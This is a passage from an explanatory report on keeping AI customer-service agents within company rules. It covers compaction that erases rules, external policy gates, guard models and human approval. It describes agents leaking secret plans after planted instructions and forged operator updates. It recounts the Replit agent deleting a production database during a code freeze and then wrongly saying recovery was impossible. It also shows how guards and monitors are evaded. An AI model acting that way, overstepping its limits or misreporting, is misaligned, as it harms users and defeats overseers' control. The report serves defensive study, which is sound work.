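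Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect of compaction in controlled experiments. In each session, an early message stated a rule, a long stretch of harmless work followed, and then the user asked for something the rule prohibited. One rule banned emails to anyone outside the company. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the prohibited action. The main experiment covered nine tasks, seven models and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

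The models never broke the rule while it was visible in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. When the session had never contained the rule, they took the prohibited action in 47%, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. Rates after compaction ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 0% for GLM-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19% and Gemini-3.5-flash at 4%. Each model had only 27 episodes per condition, so a single violation moves its rate by almost four points. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by an average of 37 points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 43.

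To check the cause, Chen had another model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. These counts cover five models and include episodes in which planted text interfered with the summary, so they don't show how often ordinary compaction loses a rule. When three judges checked 81 episodes, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

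A test on GLM-5.1 separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of session length. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary.

### Which model writes the summary

The model that summarises the session need not be the one that acts on the summary. Chen tried all nine combinations of three models in these two roles, using the five tasks with company-specific rules. The share of runs with a violation was:

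| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Its good result in the main experiment therefore came largely from its summaries, which tended to keep the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, however, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, so the paper goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Each pairing of agent and summariser was run only 15 times, so 7% means one violation. The airline should still test the summarising model as carefully as the one that talks to customers, especially if it uses a cheaper model for summaries.

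### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of the nine tasks involved rules specific to one company, such as a 100-dollar spending limit or a ban on non-English emails. The other four involved general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the safety norms.

Chen attributes the gap to training. Developers train models to refuse certain dangerous requests whether or not an operator mentions them, so the refusal can persist after the written rule has left the context. Models receive no such training on this airline's requirement that refunds above 500 dollars be approved. If R1 disappears from the context, a refund of 640 dollars looks like ordinary good service.

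R2 falls between the two groups. Compaction did not increase disclosures of social security numbers, but violations of the ban on outside emails rose by 62 points. An agent that had lost R2 might still refuse to read out a social security number but email a booking record to an outside address. General safety tests would probably miss this failure, because they focus on norms that models learned in training.

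### How far the measurements carry over

The experiment used deliberately short summaries. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows several pages for a summary may therefore lose fewer rules than the headline figure suggests. But long sessions are compacted more than once, and over four rounds of compaction violations rose from 0% to 78%.

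The method of shortening also matters. Dropping the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, while a method that always kept the oldest message led to none, because that message contained the rule. With the summariser from LangMem, an existing memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. All these results come from a single author's simulated tasks, with few runs per condition. They show that compaction can remove a rule and that violations follow, but the airline can't use 30% as an estimate for its own service.

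### Keeping the rule through compaction

The simplest protection is to put the rule in a part of the context that the harness doesn't summarise. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. R1 to R5 are therefore fairly safe from compaction if the airline's harness resends the whole system prompt with every call. A temporary rule that the agent retrieves during a storm, or a customer's request not to cancel her return flight, is less safe.

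Chen proposes "constraint pinning" for such rules. The harness copies each rule into a separate store, inserts it word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains it. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The inserted text was one short policy of about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. A full handbook of fare conditions would need far more space. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in its original place, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

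OpenClaw users can do something similar by putting lasting rules in the agent's instruction and memory files, which survive compaction, instead of in the chat. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the software's maintainers, recommends this. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that after the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its persistent memory that it must present a plan and get her consent before any bulk action. The result for memory entries suggests that a file helps only if the harness puts its contents back into the context.

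According to Chen, pinning works only for rules that someone can write as a quotable sentence. It can also fail when a recent message contains a fake operator announcement that a new policy replaces the pinned one. Such messages raised violations from 0% to 17% in tests with 60 runs per condition. Adding a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered the rate only to 10%. The model receives both the real rule and the false update as text, and can't reliably tell which one the operator wrote. Chen concludes that real updates need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

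Even preserving a rule perfectly only restores the compliance the model showed before compaction. The larger run had no violations when the rule was visible or pinned, but the 95% interval extended to 1.4%, or about four violations in 300 cases.

The agent also needs facts from earlier in the session to apply its rules. R4 may remain in the system prompt while the summary wrongly records that the customer passed the identity check. If the airline counts two refunds on one booking together under R1, a summary that omits the first refund, of 300 dollars, makes the second look permissible. The airline's own software should therefore store completed checks and refund totals outside the conversation, where a gate that doesn't depend on the context can read them before any money moves.

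## Rules enforced outside the model

A rule in the context can only influence what the model proposes. A gate, which is ordinary software between the model and a tool, determines whether the proposal takes effect. The gate can enforce R1 even after a summary of the context has omitted it, provided that every refund passes through the gate and the rule is coded correctly.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

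In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". During a code freeze, the agent deleted the live production database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

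The wording of the instructions comes from Lemkin's account and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said that it "should never be possible". The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked", is generated text and weak evidence of the cause.

In response, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can delete only test data. Replit also started work on a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code.

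The incident appears to be the one Baracaldo cites as an example of "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo's framework covers the strictness of a rule, the hardness of its mechanism, and where in the system the control sits. Firmer wording in the prompt or better training still leaves the operator with one layer of protection, because both work through the same model. A restriction at the database adds another layer.

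### How a gate handles a refund

Access-control engineers usually build a gate from three separate parts: an enforcement point that intercepts the action, a decision point that evaluates the rules, and a store that holds the rules. The airline can then lower its refund limit without changing the code that pays customers.

A request for 640 dollars might pass through the following steps. They are based on FORGE, a research system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, designed to check agents' actions:

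1. The model emits a tool call for a refund of 640 dollars.
2. The harness holds the call, so no money moves.
3. The gate finds the message that led to the call and waits until its record of the session includes everything that came before.
4. The gate collects the relevant facts, such as the amount, the verified identity behind the request, earlier events in the session and any approvals in the airline's systems.
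5. The gate evaluates the policy. A rule that denies the call overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies either way, a default chosen by the airline decides.
6. The harness either makes the payment or returns the reason for the denial to the model, which can then correct its request or explain the problem to the customer.

R1 also needs a way to send the call for approval. The harness can put the request in a supervisor's queue and tell the model that it is pending. When the supervisor approves the request, the approval system records the approval and the harness resubmits the call to the gate.

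The gate reaches the same verdict on the same facts, whether the model made the call because of a persuasive customer, a forged announcement or a faulty summary. A model that complies with R1 99% of the time would break it about three times in 300 cases, and a correct gate that sees every refund would stop all three. Repeating a call doesn't change the verdict either. In one of FORGE's tests, an agent misled by a planted document tried nine times to email secret plans to an outsider, and the gate blocked every attempt.

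### Three conditions for a reference monitor

Security engineers have a long-standing standard for such gates, the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set three conditions for the mechanism that checks access:

- **It must always run.** Every relevant action has to pass through it. If the airline's agent can also issue travel certificates and goodwill credits, a check on the refund tool alone leaves two other ways to give money away.
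- **Nobody under its control can tamper with it.** An agent that can edit the policy file can raise its own limit.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** People have to be able to analyse and test it thoroughly. They can do this for twenty lines of payment code, but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE never runs an action the policy denies, provided two conditions hold. The monitor must intercept every action the policy covers before it takes effect, and the facts supplied to the policy must be true. The airline would have to establish both for its own installation. It would also have to trust FORGE's policy engine and the code that intercepts calls and tracks events, which together are much harder to verify than a short payment check.

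### Permissions, sandboxes and fixed sequences

Many rules can be enforced with simpler controls than FORGE. The simplest is to withhold a permission. If the agent's database account can't read passport numbers, no message can get the agent to reveal them. In another FORGE test, an agent with a lower security clearance could list only the files at its own level. It never saw the top-secret file's name, so it never tried to open the file.

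A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits a program's access to resources such as files and network addresses. It suits an agent that writes and runs code, since nobody can list in advance everything such code might do. Palumbo and colleagues object that sandboxes are often too coarse. A ban on all external email would block booking confirmations as well as leaks of customer records.

The harness can also enforce the order of steps. For R4, the airline's software could itself check the customer's identity and offer the model the account tools only after the check succeeds. FORGE's policy for an online shop similarly limits the agent to the login tools, a calculator and a transfer to a human until a customer has logged in. If a second customer logs in during the same session, the agent's account operations remain restricted to the first customer.

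### What blocking can and cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if all it does is watch a system's steps and stop the system before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. His argument treats an execution σ as a sequence of steps and writes P(σ) when the mechanism accepts that sequence. Three requirements follow from how the mechanism works:

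1. It judges each execution separately, so a system complies if P(σ) holds for every execution σ the system can produce.
2. If P(τ) is false for some beginning τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The mechanism can't see the future, and the system might stop before a later step repairs the violation.
3. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i. Otherwise the mechanism would never reach a point at which to step in.

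Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never identify and block a violation of a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Schneider proved that watching and blocking can enforce only safety properties.

R4 is a safety property that a monitor can enforce with very little memory. The monitor starts in an "unverified" state, in which it permits no account changes, and moves to a "verified" state after a successful identity check. R1 is also a safety property, because a payment above the limit without approval is a definite bad event.

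Such monitors can block actions but cannot make a system act. Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce, a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can block any other action, but the seller can still stop work and keep the money. Similarly, an idle airline agent would comply fully with R1, R2 and R4, because it would pay nothing, send nothing and change nothing. The airline has to ensure useful service by other means.

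### The deadline for complaints

The two-day limit makes R5 a safety property, because once 48 hours pass without an answer, the airline has broken the rule and can't undo the breach. Without the deadline, R5 would be a liveness property, because the airline could still answer a complaint that had waited a year.

Blocking still can't enforce R5 because, as Schneider notes, a monitor can stop a program but not time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this point precise by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can watch the clock and block logins until the ban ends. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it can't stop the clock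 from passing the deadline.

The airline therefore needs software that starts actions. Basin and colleagues mention later models of enforcement in which a monitor can insert actions as well as suppress them. For R5, a timer could move an unanswered complaint to the top of the queue after 24 hours and alert a duty manager after 36. As long as the timer and the alert system work, the software can ensure that every late complaint reaches a named person, but not that this person writes a useful answer. The software could send a prepared reply after 47 hours, but the airline would first have to decide whether an acknowledgement counts as an answer.

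Schneider also suggests counting steps instead of seconds. The airline could prohibit the agent from handling more than 100 other cases while a complaint waits. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the agent after the hundredth case. That would pressure the staff to answer the complaint, but it would leave other customers without service until they did.

### Three refunds of 200 dollars

The obvious program for R1 checks each call:

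```
if amount > 500 and not approved: hold
```

An agent that pays three refunds of 200 dollars passes this check each time, so the customer receives 600 dollars without approval. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, for example if the agent handles the ticket, the baggage fee and the seat fee as separate requests.

To catch this, the rule has to add up refunds. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logical language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has the form `H :- A, B.` and means that H holds if A and B both hold. One FORGE rule stops a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 lines of its changes lack a security scan. The same technique works for refunds:

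```
Refunded(c, total) :- Customer(c),
    total = sum x : { PaidRefund(c, _, x) }.

Deny(a) :- Refund(a, c, x), Refunded(c, total),
    total + x > 500, not Approved(a).
```

Here c is a customer, x is an amount and a is the proposed action. The underscore stands for the payment number, which the calculation ignores but the record must contain. Datalog stores facts as a set, so without payment numbers, two refunds of 200 dollars to the same customer would be the same fact and count once.

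| Refund requested | Already paid | Total after payment | Limit per call | Limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 0 dollars | 200 dollars | Passes | Passes |
| 200 dollars | 200 dollars | 400 dollars | Passes | Passes |
| 200 dollars | 400 dollars | 600 dollars | Passes | Needs approval |

The airline still has to settle several questions that the English version of R1 leaves open. If the sum covers all time, a frequent flyer will eventually need approval for a ten-dollar refund. If it covers only 90 days, a customer can avoid approval by spreading refunds over a longer period. The airline must also decide whether vouchers count and whether two accounts with the same payment card belong to one customer.

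The totals should come from the payment system, which also covers refunds from earlier conversations. Simultaneous calls can still cause an overpayment. Suppose the customer has already received 300 dollars and two calls for 200 dollars arrive together. If the gate checks both before either payment is recorded, each appears to bring the total to exactly 500 dollars, and the customer ends up with 700. To prevent this, the gate has to process each customer's refunds one at a time or reserve the amount before it releases the payment.

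An approval also has to apply to a particular refund. Under FORGE's airline policy, a customer's confirmation counts if it came at any earlier point in the conversation, even if it was about a different reservation. If the airline treated supervisors' approvals this way, one approval would let through every later refund in the conversation. Each approval should name the customer, the booking and the amount, and the gate should accept it only once.

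### Where the data came from

R2 is harder to check than R1 because an email call doesn't show where its text came from. If the agent summarised a booking record and translated the summary into Spanish, a search for the record's wording would find nothing.

FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to the earlier events on which it may depend. Palumbo and colleagues use these links in the following rules, shown here with one variable renamed:

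```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event has the HasSecret label if it brings in sensitive data or depends on another event with that label. The label therefore carries over from the booking record to the summary, the translation and the email. The Tainted label spreads the same way but starts from untrusted input, such as a document from outside the company. The last rule blocks any external message that has both labels, such as one an agent sends when it follows a planted instruction to send secrets to an attacker.

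The airline needs a stricter version, because R2 also covers leaks without an attacker. It could replace the last rule with this one:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a),
    not PermittedRecipient(a).
```

PermittedRecipient has to compare the record's owner with the message's recipient. Otherwise the gate would either stop the agent from telling a customer when her own flight leaves or allow it to tell her about someone else's flight.

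FORGE can't detect which parts of the context a model used, so it treats each output as depending on every message in the history. After one booking lookup, even a message about the airline's opening hours gets the HasSecret label. Schneider explains why a monitor can't enforce an exact rule here. Whether information flowed from a record into a message depends on what the message would have contained if the record had been different, and a monitor observes only what happened. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless messages.

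Palumbo and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They planted a document with the claim that a compliance audit required the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the five trials run under each of three configurations, and it still completed all the legitimate email tasks. Five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show a clear difference. Average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, partly because the agent kept trying after the gate had blocked it.

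### Results on customer-service tasks

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, the benchmark whose booking interface lets agents break the airline's cancellation rules. They translated the airline policy and a retail policy into several dozen Datalog rules each. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times with the gate and four times without it. The prompt included the written policy in both conditions.

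| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: average success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline: success in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail: average success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail: success in all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. A gate that only blocks calls can raise the success rate because the agent receives the reason for each denial and can choose a better action. In the 600 airline trials with the gate, FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 52 of those trials. Of the blocked calls, 42 were cancellations that failed the eligibility check and 22 would have added bags that the customer hadn't requested.

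The team split the combinations of model and airline task by whether the gate had blocked anything. Average success was 38.6% without the gate and 69.7% with it in combinations where it had blocked something, and 84.8% in both conditions where it had not. This suggests that the gain came from the gate's interventions.

These figures measure task completion rather than compliance. τ²-Bench mainly grades the final state of the database and doesn't check whether the agent followed every rule along the way. In the retail trials without the gate, agents looked up products 32 times before the customer had logged in. These lookups occurred in 17 trials, 13 of which received full marks. The Datalog rules also come from the same written policies as the tasks, so an airline with less carefully written rules may gain less.

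The checks themselves took almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Airline tasks took an average of 67.1 seconds without the gate and 70.7 seconds with it, and the average cost rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents per task.

Repeated attempts after a denial can add time and expense. In a system that answers questions about drug safety, a gate required agents to get approval before querying a US government database. Without the gate, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none, but average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and cost rose by about a fifth. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

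### Missing rules, open paths and false facts

A gate enforces the rules written for it, which may not match the policy the organisation intended. The written policies in τ²-Bench allow agents to make only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's Datalog rules didn't include this limit. In the airline trials, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of turns with tool calls without the gate, and in 34.0% with it.

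Operators can use a language model to translate their policies into Datalog, but the translation may omit or distort a condition. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a corresponding rule and that every rule is based on the original text. For R1, the airline should also test cases that are easy to miss when reading the English sentence, such as split refunds and reused approvals.

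Actions can also bypass the gate. FORGE intercepts tool calls and two common libraries for web requests, but not network connections that code opens in other ways. Schneider warned in 2000 that a system may have many ways to send messages, some of them deep inside it, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. For R2, these include the agent's chat replies as well as email, because a customer who reads somebody else's booking in the chat has received a customer record.

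Even a correct rule on a complete gate gives the wrong answer if the facts it relies on are false. FORGE's airline policy takes the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation, so a customer whose insurance covers illness can pass the check by falsely claiming to be ill. For R4, the gate can confirm that an identity check succeeded, but it can't detect that a thief supplied the correct details.

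Operators can reduce this risk by taking facts from the system that produced them instead of from the agent's account. One FORGE policy prevents a coding agent from publishing code until a security scanner has passed it. The policy reads the scanner's output, so the agent can't satisfy it by claiming that the scan succeeded. If the scanner misses a flaw, the policy would still allow the code to be published.

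### The cost of blocking too much

A strict rule can stop legitimate work as well as violations. Palumbo and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. They ran GPT-4o, an older model, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times under each of several controls. In all the results below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

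| Additional control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of tools permitted for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with rules about each action and its destination | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with rules about the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The context-level rules block any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the conversation, so an agent that has read one email from outside can do little else. The action-level rules also check whether the user requested the action and where its destination came from. If the user supplied the recipient's address, the agent may write to it even after reading an untrusted document. The action-level rules let through slightly more attacks than the context-level rules, but also nearly twice as many ordinary tasks.

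The benchmark counts some blocked attempts as successful attacks. When the team corrected for this, the success rates fell to 0.2% for the FORGE policy with rules about each action and 0.3% for the one with rules about the whole context. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written reply, which the gate didn't check in this test.

The customer-service results were better because the rules closely matched what counted as a correct action, so a denied action was usually a real mistake. Whether the agent has read something from outside is a much poorer guide to whether an email is harmful. An airline should expect little disruption from R1, which relies on amounts and approvals, and considerably more from R2, where the label spreads to everything the agent writes after a lookup.

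### Statements that no simple rule can judge

Such rules still largely cannot enforce R3, because deciding whether an answer is complete for a particular customer takes judgement. In FORGE, a rule can call a language model to make such judgements. In one demonstration, a manager asked a personal assistant when its user was free. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. A rule called a model to check whether the draft revealed reasons for the user's absence, and the gate blocked the draft. The second draft gave only the times, and the gate let it through.

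Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check is probabilistic and that its error rate under attack is unknown. The airline could use the same method for R3 by having a model judge whether each answer includes all the relevant fare conditions. The gate would then block every answer the model judged incomplete, but it would let through any incomplete answer the model wrongly approved.

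## Guard models and human approval

Some actions need a judgement that a rule-based gate can't easily make. Suppose a customer asks to move her flight, the agent explains that it has to cancel her old, non-refundable ticket first, and she answers "OK, fine". A gate can confirm that she replied, but it can't easily determine whether she agreed to lose the fare or only acknowledged the explanation. Deciding whether an answer about fares is misleading takes the same kind of judgement. Before such an action takes effect, the airline can have a guard model (a second model that checks proposed actions or outputs against the rules) assess it, or have a person approve or refuse it.

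### What a guard model sees and returns

The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) receives the user's request, the proposed tool call, the written policy, the visible state of the system and the tool's definition. It returns one of five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. A call violates the policy if it uses a forbidden tool, involves a record outside the permitted set, or fails a condition on its parameters or the system's state.

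For customer service, a guard usually needs the conversation too. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, examined 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-Bench and found that 29 depended on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. Suppose that half of all booking calls follow a clear confirmation from the customer and half follow none, and that the calls themselves look identical. A guard that sees only the call has to treat them all alike. If p(H, A) is the probability that call A complies given the history H, then leaving out the history raises the guard's lowest achievable squared error by

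E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

In the example, p is 1 for half the calls and 0 for the other half, so this term is 0.25. A guard that output "50% likely to comply" every time would do equally well.

PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' system, reads the whole conversation. The harness calls it only when the agent proposes to change something, such as a booking. The guard marks each requirement on a checklist for the tool the agent is trying to use as met or not met, then returns a pass or a block with a short message about what is missing. In a version without the checklist, a GPT 5.4 agent succeeded in 26% of the runs that required a change. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the guard's input, the agent succeeded in none of 104.

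Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, replaces most approval requests with a guard model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the guard to allow an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. The guard performed worse when Anthropic included the omitted text.

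The two designs probably differ because users give consent differently in each setting. A programmer's instruction usually makes sense by itself, but an airline customer's "OK, fine" means little without the question before it. The airline's guard therefore needs to see what the agent told the customer, but not the agent's private reasoning.

### How many violations get through

Shang and colleagues tested their guard on 1,070 synthetic episodes, half of which included a violating call. Every violating call used a permitted tool, so the guard had to examine amounts, records or context. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, and the guard was Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model.

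| Set-up | Threat episodes in which a violating call ran | Harmless episodes with a refusal or block |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.50% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| Guard before training | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Guard after training | 8.22% | 7.48% |

The training had ten rounds. In each round, another model wrote requests designed to get past the guard, and software ran the resulting calls in a resettable environment. The guard then learned from equal numbers of compliant and violating calls. Training more than halved the violations that got through, but it also doubled the share of harmless episodes in which the guard blocked a call.

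The guard judged calls from an agent that had not seen the policy. The table therefore compares a prompt alone with a guard alone, whereas an airline would use both. Before training, the guard marked 96.67% of violating calls as "verify" or higher, but many of those calls still ran because only "block" stopped a call in this test. An airline with such a guard has to decide who or what verifies a call marked "verify", and its harness has to hold the call until it is verified.

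The test policies came from the same templates as the training policies, so the guard may do worse on an airline's own rules. On recorded runs from another benchmark, VIOLA, it let violations through in 18.75% of the violating runs and blocked something in 12 of the 18 compliant ones. Shang and colleagues suggest using a guard for rules that nobody has turned into code, which excludes simple limits such as R1's.

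PolicyGuard's results come from the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench. With the guard, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6's six-point gain amounts to only three tasks, and several of the single-model results could be due to chance, but the pooled results support a real gain.

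The gain was clearest on tasks where the agent had to refuse. With the guard, all three models handled all 24 of these tasks correctly in every attempt. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on only five of the 26 tasks that required a change, with or without the guard.

Kang and colleagues also had simulated customers falsely claim that a supervisor had approved their request. The guarded GPT 5.4 agent resisted in all four attempts on 21 of the 24 refusal tasks, while the unguarded agent did so on 18.

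PolicyGuard doesn't check ordinary replies, so an agent could promise a customer 640 dollars without triggering it. A guard for R3 would have to check those replies too. The benchmarks above measure judgements about tool calls, so a guard that scores well on them may still miss a misleading sentence in a reply.

### Catching the steps an agent leaves out

An agent can also break a procedure by skipping a step, and a guard that runs only before certain actions may detect this too late or not at all. In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, for instance, the agent has to diagnose a fault before it tells the customer how to fix it. If it gives the instructions first, it breaks the procedure without making any change that would trigger the guard.

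Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove that a guard can guarantee a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. Their system follows the whole procedure:

1. Before deployment, a model turns the written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, looking up the booking and asking for confirmation. People check the graph against the policy.
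2. After each message from the customer, the guard finds the point in the graph that each open request has reached.
3. It moves past every step that the conversation or the tool results show to be complete, and stops at the first incomplete one.
4. It tells the agent to carry out that step, and ordinary software stores the position for the next turn.

For R4, PolicyGuide would remind the agent to check the customer's identity before proposing any change to her account. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and guard, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average across three domains. It rose from 46% to 62% in airline, from 60% to 61% in retail and from 19% to 61% in telecom, where the order of steps matters most.

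With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right result and completed every required step of the telecom procedure in order in 56.2% of 160 runs, compared with 17.5% without a guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuide is also easy to bypass. It blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call gets it through. If the guard fails, the conversation continues without it. The airline could add a gate that blocks unauthorised changes in both cases. The guard costs about 40 cents per conversation. Because it runs mainly when a customer writes, it can't replace the timer that R5 needs for unanswered complaints.

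### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 violate a rule. The guard catches 92% of the violations and wrongly flags 1.2% of the permitted actions.

| | Violations | Permitted actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | about 119 | about 165 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 9,831 | about 9,835 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 46 of the 165 alarms, or 28%, are right. If p is the share of actions that violate a rule, r the share of violations caught and f the share of permitted actions wrongly flagged, then the share of correct alarms is

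pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If only 5 of the 10,000 actions were violations, the same guard would be right in about 4% of its alarms. With 50 violations, a guard that caught every one would still be right in only 30% of its alarms. Cutting wrong flags from 1.2% to 0.4% would instead raise that share to 54%.

Anthropic's guard has a fast first stage and a slower second stage, which reasons before it decides and re-examines only the calls the first stage flagged. Of 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. However, the full system missed more violations than the first stage alone. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be below 10% or close to 30%.

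In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The airline's guard could make the same mistake with "OK, fine". *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guards change their verdict when the operation stays the same but the authorisation differs. The airline could build similar test pairs from its own cases, such as one cancellation with clear consent and an identical one without it.

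The harm from a false alarm depends on where the alarm goes. If the harness returns it to the agent, the agent usually loses one attempt and tries another way. If all 165 alarms go to a supervisor who needs five minutes for each, she spends nearly 14 hours on them and finds nothing wrong in almost three quarters. If she then approves half of the real violations she reviews, 27 of the original 50 take effect, including the 4 that the guard missed.

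### What a person needs in order to judge

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and attributed the problem in 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). These requests showed a command but not its effect. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever code that file contains.

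A supervisor who sees only "Refund 640 dollars? Yes/No" has the same problem. To decide, she needs the customer's request verbatim, the fare conditions, the flight's status, any earlier refunds and the reason the case needs approval. These should come from the airline's systems, not the agent's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

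The supervisor also needs time. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, someone who uses an agent for her own work has to pursue her goal and supervise the agent at once, and often can't keep up. The airline can avoid part of this conflict by assigning approvals to someone who isn't judged on how quickly she closes cases.

For R1, her refusal should also close every other route to the same payment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person had refused several requests, only to see the agent continue by another route, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

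### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users give it more freedom.

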